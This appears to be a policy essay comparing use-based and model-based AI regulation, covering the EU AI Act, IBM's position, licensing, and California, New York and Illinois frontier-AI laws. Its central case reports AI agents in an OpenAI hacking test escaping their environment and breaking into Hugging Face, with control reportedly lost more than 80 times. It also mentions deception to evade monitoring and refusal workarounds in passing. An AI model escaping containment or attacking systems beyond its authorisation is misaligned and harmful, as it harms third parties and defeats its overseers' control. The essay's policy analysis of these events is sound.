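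Leclerc also helped lead digital policy work at the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, as a committee vice-chair. The chamber, Google and Microsoft had by far the most meetings on AI with members of Parliament, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Members registered 277 such meetings in 2023, up to mid-October, and 185 of them were with industry and trade associations. Little public information exists about what the lobbyists said, so these figures are evidence that they had access to members, but not that they got results.

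The campaign group's evidence of direct lobbying concerns other companies, and its report does not mention IBM. Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not [...] the technology", and Google later urged negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models. OpenAI had argued to the EU for regulating applications shortly before it released ChatGPT, about six months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences.

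### The final compromise

The Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November combined the two approaches. It kept the use-based groups and added two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models, the Act's name for foundation models (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The stricter level applied to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Under the draft, a model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

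The final Act lowered the figure to 10²⁵, a tenth as much computing power, and so covered more models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Every developer of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation about the model and its training, and give it to regulators on request.
- Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
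- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two unless their models pose systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must do four more things:

- Evaluate the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
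- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it does not need a license to release the model. It may also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can later demand information, test the model, require changes and, if necessary, order the developer to withdraw it from the market. The agency Altman proposed would have had a similar power to remove a model, but it could also have stopped the release.

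The Act follows IBM's idea closely for hiring, credit, policing and other listed uses. Its duty to inform customers is also close to what Montgomery had requested. The Act departs from IBM's idea mainly in its duties for systemic risk, which depend on a model's capabilities even if nobody has put the model to a high-risk use.

### IBM's reaction

IBM welcomed the result anyway. When Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, Montgomery called it "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and said its risk-based approach matched IBM's commitment to ethical AI. The press release from IBM (2024) did not mention the duties on models, but it offered customers the company's watsonx.governance product to help them comply.

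In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) explained that developers can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. IBM was among the first 26 or so companies to sign, Kroet (2025) reported, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Meta refused.

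By signing, IBM showed that it was willing to work under rules on models, although in 2021 it had asked for suppliers of pre-trained models to be spared. The signature is weaker evidence that IBM had changed its mind, because the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign. The safety chapter also concerns only developers of models with systemic risk.

### Delays and enforcement in 2026

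The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. By that spring legislators were negotiating a delay until December 2027, but the talks collapsed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The main dispute was over machinery and medical devices, which the centre-right in Parliament, with Germany's backing, wanted to regulate under the laws for their own sectors instead of the AI Act. IBM had made a comparable argument in the United States, that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. The negotiators set no date for further talks, so the August deadline would stand unless a later deal changed it.

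Legislators were thus trying to postpone the part of the Act closest to precision regulation. The duties on models had applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later for new models, and gains it in August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

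OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models, was making inquiries about both companies after their AI agents had hacked other firms. In early December the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

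Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Spanish presidency's earlier draft also excluded such work. If the agents were running on unreleased models in an internal test, the lawyers have a strong argument from the text.

Their argument is weaker for a model that was already on sale, since a developer's duties to secure it and report serious incidents do not obviously stop during a test. In the spring Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain read the Act more broadly, arguing that its rules on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including the first stage of training. He thought the AI Office had a legal basis for some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos model if the company planned to release it in the EU.

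The Act withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but it uses that phrase to mean planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a closed test and reaches another company's computers does not fit that description well.

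## Whether rules on uses can cover frontier models

The break-in that has divided lawyers in Europe is also a hard case for precision regulation, because it happened before any customer had used the AI involved. IBM assumes that AI becomes risky when someone uses it on people. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues), published in July 2023, soon after the Senate hearing, argued that the most capable models can be dangerous before then. It remains a good statement of the case for rules on models.

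### Where harm begins

Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for particular sectors were valuable but would probably miss some of the most severe risks. One reason is that a developer may not know what its model can do. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly, though researchers dispute how often this really happens. Users discover more skills after release by connecting the model to other software or asking it to reason step by step.

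Models can also spread beyond their developer's control. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for its LLaMA model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. A thief could also steal a model before its release, and a developer could use a powerful model internally without ever releasing it.

IBM's side can reasonably reply that a stolen model hurts nobody until someone uses it. Anderljung and colleagues also accepted that the models of 2023 did not yet seem to have the capabilities they feared. The disagreement is over whether the law can still act in time once the use begins. Unlike a bank, a criminal with a stolen model will ignore a legal requirement to complete an impact assessment.

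In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents running on experimental versions of its models. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

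This incident involved no bank, hospital or employer on which a rule about uses could place a duty. IBM could argue that testing a hacking agent is a high-risk use, which would make OpenAI the deployer as well as the developer. A law that listed such tests would have covered the incident, but legislators would have had to think of them beforehand. Their reason for listing them would also have been the model's capabilities, since the same test with a weak model would have endangered nobody.

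The incident also counts against what William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told Blumenthal's subcommittee in September 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he called uncontrollable general AI science fiction and said humans would always decide how much decision-making power to give AI models. OpenAI had told its agents to hack but had not decided to let them attack another company.

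A later lawsuit gives IBM's position more support. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which is about AI. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta's office said in a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), that the laws against harming the public were not new, though the technology might be. Montgomery had made much the same point about banks that discriminate.

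However, the suit came four months after the attack, and a court has yet to decide whether the old laws apply. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that its responses to subpoenas contained little that wasn't already public. If so, existing law let the state seek a penalty but gave it little information about what was happening inside the company. Bonta evidently thought existing law was not enough, because in September he and 24 other attorneys general had asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing at frontier developers.

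### Who is able to prevent it

In her written answers to the Senate, Montgomery (2023) said that rules should target the organisations "best equipped to remediate problems". This is a sensible principle, but the best-equipped organisation isn't always the deployer.

Regulating uses mostly works for a loan decision, because the bank knows the applicant, the purpose and the law on lending, while the model's developer may know none of them. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that whether an action is harmful can depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see while building a model. Their example was copywriting, which can be used for a company's internal messages or for a propagandist's disinformation.

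*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, takes the opposite view on dangerous capabilities. Developers usually know more than their customers about how a model works and, unlike their customers, can change its training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests.

Hirono objected at the hearing that one tool can write both a joke and material for election fraud. This is difficult for precision regulation because the fraudster is the deployer. A law against fraud lets prosecutors punish that person afterwards, but a duty to assess and disclose risks would be useless. Only the developer can refuse the request or close the account. In September 2026, according to Bonta's office, Anthropic reported that it had found people trying to use its models for weapons development, espionage and cybercrime. A bank regulator would have had no reason to look for these uses.

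Licensing would not fully solve the problem Hirono raised either. A licensed model could still write the joke and the fraudulent leaflet, and users have repeatedly found ways around the refusals developers train into their models. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control, since it cannot see what people do with their copies. Duties on developers can make misuse harder, but the law would still need rules for people who misuse the models.

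*From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that regulating both stages is normal. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and doctors must prescribe it properly. Aircraft manufacturers, airlines and pilots all have to meet standards. Medicine is an imperfect precedent, because regulators approve a drug to treat particular conditions, whereas a foundation model has no fixed list of uses. Aviation is a better one, because regulators certify aircraft engines as well as the aircraft that carry them. Montgomery's contrast between tools and the things people build with them therefore does not hold in every industry.

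These examples suggest that a government can regulate both a technology and its uses, though they do not prove that AI models need approval before release. IBM's case for rules on credit and hiring would still hold if Congress also regulated frontier models.

### Whether licensing would protect incumbents

Krishna's objection to licensing, that it would burden small and open-source developers and entrench large ones, is most persuasive for open-weight models. A licence might require a developer to monitor its users and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A company that has published its model's weights can do neither, because it no longer controls the copies. Legislators could therefore ban open release above the licensing threshold without debating a ban.

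Anderljung and colleagues were willing to accept this cost for some models. They called open release an important public good but compared dangerous models to software flaws, which researchers don't disclose until the affected company has had time to fix them. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually fix a flaw within months, while nobody knows when a dangerous model will become safe to publish.

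Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies, and Wheeler drew on his experience there in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024). He wrote that broadcast licences were meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but that the industry had gradually weakened those conditions until the licences mainly protected their holders.

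One weakness in his analogy is that radio frequencies are scarce, so one station's licence keeps another off the air, whereas a government could license every AI developer that passed its tests. He is more convincing about evasion. The FCC can find a pirate radio station by tracing its signal, but modifying an open model on a laptop produces no such signal.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute worried that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which large companies pointed to their licences and carried on without facing real liability. Her criticism is compatible with Krishna's, because paperwork that is trivial for a company the size of Google could still put a start-up out of business.

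The usual reply is to set the threshold high. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and each does so only once or twice a year. A threshold based on computing power would exempt everyone else and would rise over time. This answers much of the objection about small developers, but not the one about open models, because a large company can also publish its model's weights.

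*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the legal thresholds for computing power are static, although the amount used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Regulators also depend on the figures developers report. A fixed threshold will gradually catch more ordinary developers, but one that keeps rising will eventually exempt models as capable as those that once worried legislators. Developers can also move some of a larger model's abilities below the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's output.

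*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses other measures, such as the cost of training, the model's results on tests of dangerous skills and its number of commercial users. Test results measure the risk most directly, but a developer only gets them once it has a model to test, which is too late if the law is meant to cover training.

The suspicion of regulatory capture is fair, given who supported licensing. At the September 2023 hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined Altman in calling for licences for advanced models. *Frontier AI Regulation* had several co-authors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although it warned that licensing could concentrate power and that industry expertise could bias the rules. These companies' interests are a reason to check who would write the tests, but they don't show that the risks are invented. IBM's opposition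 to licensing calls for the same caution, because IBM has a commercial interest in open models.

### Existing agencies or a specialised body

Britain tried something close to IBM's plan. Its government announced in March 2023 that it would regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself", and relied on existing regulators to do so. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the Alan Turing Institute had found in 2022 that these regulators lacked expertise and resources and coordinated poorly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained that the plan failed to regulate AI development "where there is no regulator".

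By February 2024 the same government expected that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems. The Labour Party promised such rules before it won that year's election but did not commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session. Britain created an expert body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which in some ways resembles the advisory centre that IBM wanted in Washington. The institute tests models with their developers' agreement and does not regulate. Some people want to make it the regulator, while others fear that developers would then cooperate less.

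Wheeler rejected licences but wanted a new federal agency. He argued that Congress had written most existing statutes for an industrial economy, and that someone with expertise in AI had to set and enforce standards for its effects. In May 2023 Blumenthal doubted that an under-resourced agency could keep up with the industry, but by September he was proposing an independent oversight body. He said nobody thinks that laws on airline and drug safety make rules for car safety unnecessary.

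Montgomery's point about the expertise of existing regulators does not apply to AI laboratories, because no agency has comparable experience with them. The Hugging Face case went to a state attorney general, whose office had to use subpoenas to learn about OpenAI's testing. A specialised body for frontier developers could be fairly small, and banking regulators could still oversee lending.

### What American lawmakers chose

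Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework would have licensed companies engaged in high-risk AI development. Congress did not enact it, and the states acted first.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but it would not have required a licence.

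The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had launched to promote open AI, opposed the bill. This is weaker evidence of IBM's view than a company statement would be, but it fits what Krishna had said about open models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This is close to IBM's argument, though it doesn't show that he got it from IBM. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as those the bill covered. He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

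A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and to issue a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. So the law covers some dangers that can arise before a model is released.

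Even so, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the categories Goodwin (2025) listed involve actual harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

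Legislators had narrowed some of these categories late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener, who is not a neutral source, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is plausible because that bill's definition of a safety incident included autonomous behaviour that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

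OpenAI had opposed both bills. In August 2026, after the attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had meanwhile told the EU's AI Office about the attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Europe at least had an office responsible for receiving that disclosure, whether or not the AI Act required it.

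New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, a first for an American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

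None of the three states requires a licence. Their laws still regulate models, but they come close to IBM's thinking because they rely on disclosure, which Montgomery had also asked of developers. The laws mainly give officials information, so their effect depends heavily on whether anyone checks it. Illinois makes the clearest attempt to ensure this through its audits.

### Regulating the company

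The revenue test in these laws points to a third option: regulating the company that builds frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that a government could license either an activity or an organisation, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed licensing organisations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, developed the idea and suggested that a company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether the rules apply.

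This approach fits the Hugging Face case well. California's complaint is largely about how OpenAI ran its business, including its safety procedures, monitoring and promises to the public. A duty to test securely would apply to the company whether the agents ran on a released or experimental model, and regulators would not need to measure the computing power behind each. The main drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model could escape the rules. Rules on uses would still be necessary, because a bank can discriminate with a model from any supplier.

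Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed much stronger controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan is closer to licensing than any of the state laws are, because officials could stop a model before it was built.

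David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Anthropic could afford evaluators and assessments more easily than a new competitor could, and a compulsory wait would stop rivals from overtaking it while it slowed down. But a power to block training could also block Anthropic's own next model, so it would be an odd request if the company wanted only to protect itself from competition. The danger of capture would depend heavily on who chose the evaluators and set the tests. In their September letter, the attorneys general wanted federal regulators to select the experts and direct their work, and they asked Congress for safeguards for competition.
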